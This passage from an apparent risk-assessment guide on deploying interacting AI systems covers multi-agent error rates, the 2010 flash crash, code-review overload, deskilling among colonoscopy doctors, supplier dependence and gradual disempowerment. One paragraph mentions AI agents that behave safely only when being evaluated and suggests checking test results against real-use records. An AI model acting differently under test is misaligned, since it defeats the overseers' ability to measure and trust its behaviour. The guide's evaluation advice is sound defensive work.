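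*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. When agents worked separately and their answers were merged without being checked, errors grew to 17.2 times the level of a single agent. With a central coordinator, they grew to 4.4 times that level. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

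These figures come from a particular set of tasks, so the hospital should not multiply its own error rate by 17.2. They still undermine the assumption that adding agents makes a system safer. Each step in a purchase depends on earlier ones, so the assessor should ask whether one agent and an independent check would work better than four agents.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented failure of interacting automated systems happened before modern AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then mostly recovered. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

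*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reports that a large investor began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm that day. The investor's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

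High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.

Suppose ordinary investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 1,800. If fast traders add another 40,000 by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 5,400, although there are no more real buyers than before. The designers had used volume as a sign of how easily the market could absorb sales, but the other programs' trading made that sign unreliable.

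People still dispute how much each party contributed:

- The regulators gave the large sale and the fast traders' response the central role.
- CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, replied that the investor's sales were only 1.3% of that day's contracts and less than 9% of trading while the program ran.
- Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found, in *The Flash Crash*, that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell.
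- American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, in 2015 with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but he had apparently switched off his main program a few minutes before the steepest fall.

CME's percentages are a weak defence of the selling program, because a program designed to sell 9% of the volume will always look like a small part of the market. Kirilenko's result is more useful to an assessor. If the fast traders' programs behaved normally during the crash, testing them alone might well have found nothing wrong. The link between volume and selling speed was dangerous, and an assessor can see that without deciding who started the fall.

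The futures exchange stopped the fall with an automatic five-second pause at 2:45 pm, and prices then began to recover. A pause works whatever starts a fall, but it can create new problems. After the crash, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these pauses stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders found it hard to value funds when they could not trade the shares those funds held.

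The hospital could use a similar safeguard, such as a pause when the purchasing agent orders the same item three times in a week. It should also work out what would happen if a pause came during a real shortage.

### What carries over to AI

Engineers often know how frequently a pump fails because similar pumps have run for decades, but an AI agent may be only a few months old, and an update can make its failure record out of date. If each of the four systems in the glove purchase changes six times a year, the hospital faces 24 new combinations of versions a year. An assessment needs to name the version of each model it covers, and someone has to repeat the important tests after each change, though the hospital may not know when the supplier updates its sales agent.

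Reid and colleagues point out that some methods of oversight depend on features of current models that may not last. Assessors who rely on such a feature should record that they do, so that a later reviewer knows to reopen the assessment if the feature disappears.

Interactions between AI systems can be tested repeatedly, unlike the flooding of a power station. A hospital, for example, can run 3,000 test purchases with false quotes. If none of them leads to a wrong payment, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1 in 1,000. The tests might take a few days and cost little, but they don't show how the systems would respond to kinds of false quote that the testers left out.

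A small number of tests can also cover many combinations. For ten settings with three values each, software engineers can choose fewer than 20 runs that include every pair of values from any two settings. Like an interaction matrix for hazards, this method covers pairs, so it can miss a failure that needs three particular values together.

Quick tests are less realistic. Li and colleagues describe a method in which an AI model imitates the tools that an agent uses. A test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours to set up a real sandbox, but 31.2% of the failures it flagged were false alarms. They also found that, for similar risks, more realistic tests tended to flag unsafe behaviour more often. A good result from a simple simulation is therefore a reason to run a more realistic one.

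Unlike a pump, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and Li and colleagues list agents that behave safely only during an evaluation among the risks. The hospital can partly check for this by comparing its test results with records of real purchases. If the agent asked for confirmation in 98% of test orders but only 80% of real ones, the tests would be a poor guide to its behavior in use.

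If the supplier refuses to lend its sales agent for testing, the hospital could test with several substitutes, including some that send wrong or contradictory quotes. These tests will show how the hospital's own systems respond to mistakes, though not how often the real agent makes them. The hospital can also add a safeguard that does not depend on any of the agents, such as having a staff member count the gloves in one box from each delivery before the payment agent can release the money.

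## Finding second-order effects of AI deployment

Counting the gloves in one box from each delivery is a good safeguard while deliveries are few. If the purchasing agent starts to place smaller and more frequent orders, the staff member may have three times as many boxes to open. After months without an error, they may stop counting. Both changes can happen without a fault in any of the AI systems. They are second-order effects, which are changes in risk that come from how people, firms or institutions adapt to a system, not from the system's own output. An assessor should look first for effects that weaken the safeguards in the assessment, because the calculated risk assumes those safeguards still work as well as before.

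### Five steps

1. List every safeguard that the assessment relies on, including people who are supposed to step in.
2. Ask what the deployment changes about each one: how much work it has to handle, how much practice people get, and what it shares with the system it protects against.
3. Draw the feedback loop, with arrows from the deployment to the safeguard and from the weakened safeguard back to the deployment.
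4. Choose an early indicator, a threshold, and what to do when the indicator crosses it.
5. Expand in stages, and wait at each stage for the effects to appear.

For a software firm that gives its programmers an AI coding tool, the first few rows might be:

| Safeguard | What the deployment may change | Early indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People review each code change | They have more changes to review | Share of planted faults that they catch |
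| Staff can work without the tool | They get less practice | Results on a day without it |
| The firm can switch to another supplier | Nobody keeps the second system up to date | Time that a practice switch takes |

A remedy can also weaken a safeguard, so it should go through the same steps. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of detailed explanations that help people check an AI system's output. These explanations take time to read, and an overloaded person may accept the output unchecked. Their review maps such links across several professions but does not measure their strength.

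### A review team with too much to read

Suppose the firm's reviewers can properly check 100 code changes a day, and programmers submit 90. With the AI tool, programmers submit 188. The reviewers must then either leave 88 changes a day unchecked or spend 47% less time on each change than a proper check takes.

To compare the two, suppose also that 5% of changes contain a serious fault and that a proper review catches 60% of these. The faults that get through each day are:

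- Before the tool: 90 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.8.
- With 88 changes unreviewed: 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 88 × 0.05 = 6.4.
- With a hurried review of all 188 that catches 40%: 188 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 5.6.

The number of faults that get through review more than triples either way, even though the AI tool's code is no worse than the programmers' own. Hurrying the reviews is better here, as long as a hurried review still catches more than about 32% of the faults.

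If each fault later needs two extra changes to repair it, the 6.4 faults add 12.8 changes a day. These also go unreviewed, and 5% of them have faults of their own, so each extra change leads to 0.1 more. The branching formula gives a total of 12.8/(1 − 0.1), or about 14 extra changes a day, so this loop is a nuisance but levels off.

A feedback loop through the firm's managers could be worse. They see output double immediately, but many of the faults take months to appear. If they conclude that the firm has too many reviewers and cut review capacity to 80 changes a day, 7 faults a day get through, and output may rise again as the former reviewers start writing code. A long review queue could instead persuade the managers to hire more reviewers. An assessor should draw both loops and ask whether the managers will notice the higher output or the longer queue first.

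### A company that doubled its output

The rise from 90 to 188 has the same ratio as a real one. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the company's software) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025:

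| Measure | Before | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The company made 3.1 times as many changes as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. If the share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% over the same period, the number of such changes rose about ninefold, because the total also grew.

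He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. A large amount of obviously broken code would probably have shown up in these measures, because reviewers would have rejected it or users would have complained until someone removed it. The team also found no sign that developers followed their AI-written changes with unusually many bug fixes within two weeks.

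The same measures could easily miss slower damage. A reviewer who is too busy to read a change will not reject it, so a high merge rate may only mean that review has become more lenient. Programmers undo a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were looking for faults. The AI share of changes also rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended, and the data would not include a security hole that takes a year to find.

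The number of faults can also grow while the percentage stays flat, and the company's customers are affected by the number. In the model by He and colleagues, changes that undid earlier ones rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8. The team concludes only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories.

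### Evidence from other software projects

Other evidence on reviewers' attention is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five AI agents it covers drew more comments on average than changes by people. The extra comments could be due to closer attention or worse code.

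*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) draws on 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI changes than of others, by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change, which could mean that reviewers paid less attention or just that changes got longer. At the company that doubled its output, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so comments per line would have fallen 43% even if reviewers had left the same number on each change.

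### Setting the threshold and the stages

Comment counts are therefore a poor early indicator. The firm could instead plant known faults in test changes, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before release. Suppose it plants 20 a month and the reviewers normally catch 60%, or 12. If the firm acts whenever they catch 8 or fewer:

- With no real decline, chance alone sets off the alarm in about 6% of months, or once in a year and a half.
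- If the true rate falls to 40%, the alarm goes off in about 60% of months, and there is a 93% chance of at least one alarm within three months.

The firm should decide beforehand what it will do when an alarm goes off, such as limiting submissions until the catch rate recovers, and who can order it. TEPCO had no such rule in 2008, when its own calculations showed that a large tsunami could hit Fukushima Daiichi.

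The reviewers' limit of 100 submissions a day also restricts how many programmers can have the tool in the first stage. If the tool raises every programmer's output equally, submissions reach that limit when about 10% of the programmers have it. A pilot with a quarter of them would produce about 114 submissions a day.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the tool multiplied output by an estimated 1.51 after three months of use and 1.99 after nine, so a three-month pilot would have greatly underestimated the load on reviewers. The early adopters were also far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tool. Volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to everyone else, and it would be better to choose pilot teams at random.

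### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. Once they had the tool, doctors used it on some days and not on others. In the examinations without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval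 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a pause in Poland's national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

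One figure from the study gives the critics some support. In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. If only unassisted skill had declined, and the tool helped as much as it did in most trials, one might expect the AI-assisted rate to be above 28.4%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower both rates. But the drop to 25.3% could be due to chance, and doctors who had come to rely on the tool might search less carefully while using it.

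A later trial found no skill loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
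| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the experienced group's result is compatible with a drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since the tool did not improve their results and they may never have relied on it.

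The other long-term evidence is consistent with the Norwegian trial. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a study of 53 doctors over three years. In examinations without AI, the doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

Together, the studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss is still possible. An assessor should not assume that when the AI fails, staff will perform as well as they did before they had it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in Scientific American that skill loss has no established solution yet. A hospital can at least schedule regular days without AI and record the results.

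The benefits of AI may outweigh some skill loss. If AI raises adenoma detection from 28% to 33%, but detection without it falls to 22%, patients as a group still gain unless the AI is unavailable for more than 5/11 (about 45%) of examinations. This calculation covers only the adenomas that doctors find, and it would be a poor guide for jobs where a person's main task is to catch the AI's mistakes.

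### When the backup has the same supplier

A company can come to depend on one supplier without anyone deciding that it should. Retiring a little-used tool, for example, saves money but removes a fallback. In February 2026, the company that doubled its output retired one of its two commercial coding tools. The other was already dominant by then, though some in-house agents arrived soon afterwards.

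The remaining fallback may be to do the work by hand. In the invented firm, programmers once produced 90 changes a day without AI. If the supplier fails for five working days and they can still produce 90 a day, the firm falls 490 changes behind its new rate of 188 a day. If they are out of practice and produce only 60 a day, it falls 640 behind. By then customers may also depend on the faster service, so a return to 90 changes a day would seem slow to them.

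The risk is greater when many organisations choose the same AI supplier. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and each plans to send urgent patients to the other if its own system fails. Each system is down on 1% of days. Both are down on one day in 10,000 if they have separate suppliers whose failures are independent, but on one day in 100 if they share a supplier whose failures affect every customer.

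Each hospital's plan looks sound on its own. An assessor has to ask which suppliers neighbouring hospitals use, and whether those suppliers rent the same computing service or build on the same model. Even models from different developers can make correlated errors, so a second supplier may protect better against outages than against mistakes.

The feedback loop starts as staff learn one system and connect more software to it. Switching becomes harder and more expensive, and competitors may lose the customers they need to survive, which would make switching harder still. A firm can detect this early by practising a switch to another supplier every quarter. If the switch took one day last year and takes four this year, the firm is losing its fallback, even if its current supplier has never failed.

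### Effects that reduce risk

An assessor who looks only for harm will overestimate the danger, so step 2 should also cover ways the deployment strengthens a safeguard. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that AI can build skill in some people even if it erodes skill in others.

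AI review may help too. In the invented firm, 6.4 faults a day get past the human reviewers. An AI reviewer would have to catch 41% of these to return the share of faulty changes to its level before the tool, and 72% to return the number of faults to its earlier level. The firm could measure the AI reviewer's catch rate by giving it the planted faults that people missed, as the hospital could with its second checker.

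### Could small effects add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers argue that second-order effects could eventually threaten humanity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI system with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually make society less resilient, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

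*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without a final shock. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of this work, these institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them. No AI system has to seize power, and each step may make sense to the firm or ministry that takes it. The effects can reinforce each other, for example if firms that need few workers use their wealth to influence the law.

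In the terms of the five steps, the safeguard here is people's bargaining power, and few assessments list it because nobody installed it.

Small losses in the reliability of several safeguards can multiply. Suppose four independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, so all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If separate deployments raise each failure rate to 20%, all four fail together 16 times as often. Four assessors who each looked at one safeguard would see only that its failure rate had doubled.

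It is hard to show that a particular chain of effects will happen. If a chain has six links, and each has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶). Adding detail to a story may make it sound more convincing while making it less likely. But several chains could lead to the same outcome, so the outcome may be more likely than any one of them.

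People also adapt. The company that doubled its output added reviewers, and a society that saw its institutions serving it less and less might change the law. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest where the change that causes the harm also weakens people's ability to respond, and less persuasive where voters, courts or competitors keep their power.

A further objection is that such an argument may be impossible to refute. If unemployment rises, the chain appears to be under way, and if it doesn't, a defender can say that the effect is still to come. To avoid this, whoever proposes a chain should say beforehand what each link predicts and by when. For review overload, the predictions might be:

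| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool increases submissions | Each team's submissions rise when that team gets the tool | All teams' submissions rise together, with or without the tool |
| More submissions weaken review | Reviewers catch fewer planted faults as their load grows | They catch as many at twice the load |
| Weaker review lets more faults through | Similar changes cause more incidents if nobody reviewed them | Reviewed and unreviewed changes cause equally many |
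| Faults create more work | Repairs take up a growing share of changes within a year | The share stays flat for two years |

Gradual disempowerment is much harder to test, because there is no second society without AI to compare with. One could still look at past cases to see whether governments serve people less when they need less tax from them. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax, and some of them pay little attention to the public. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. This counts against the claim that a government stops serving people as soon as it can do without their taxes, but not against the weaker claim that needing taxes helps keep a government serving them. More direct evidence for a link would be a fall in the share of public revenue that comes from wages, followed by laws that match voters' wishes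 less often. If the share fell for ten years and laws matched voters' wishes as often as before, the link would look doubtful.

Chains like these also have no natural end, since every effect has effects of its own. The usual reasons for ending a search, such as finding nothing new, don't help when anyone can add another link in a minute. An assessor can instead stop at the first link that nobody can say how to measure, or where no answer would change what the firm does next. For the software firm, that link is probably the extra repair work. A national government could reasonably go further, because it can measure employment and tax revenue and act on the results.
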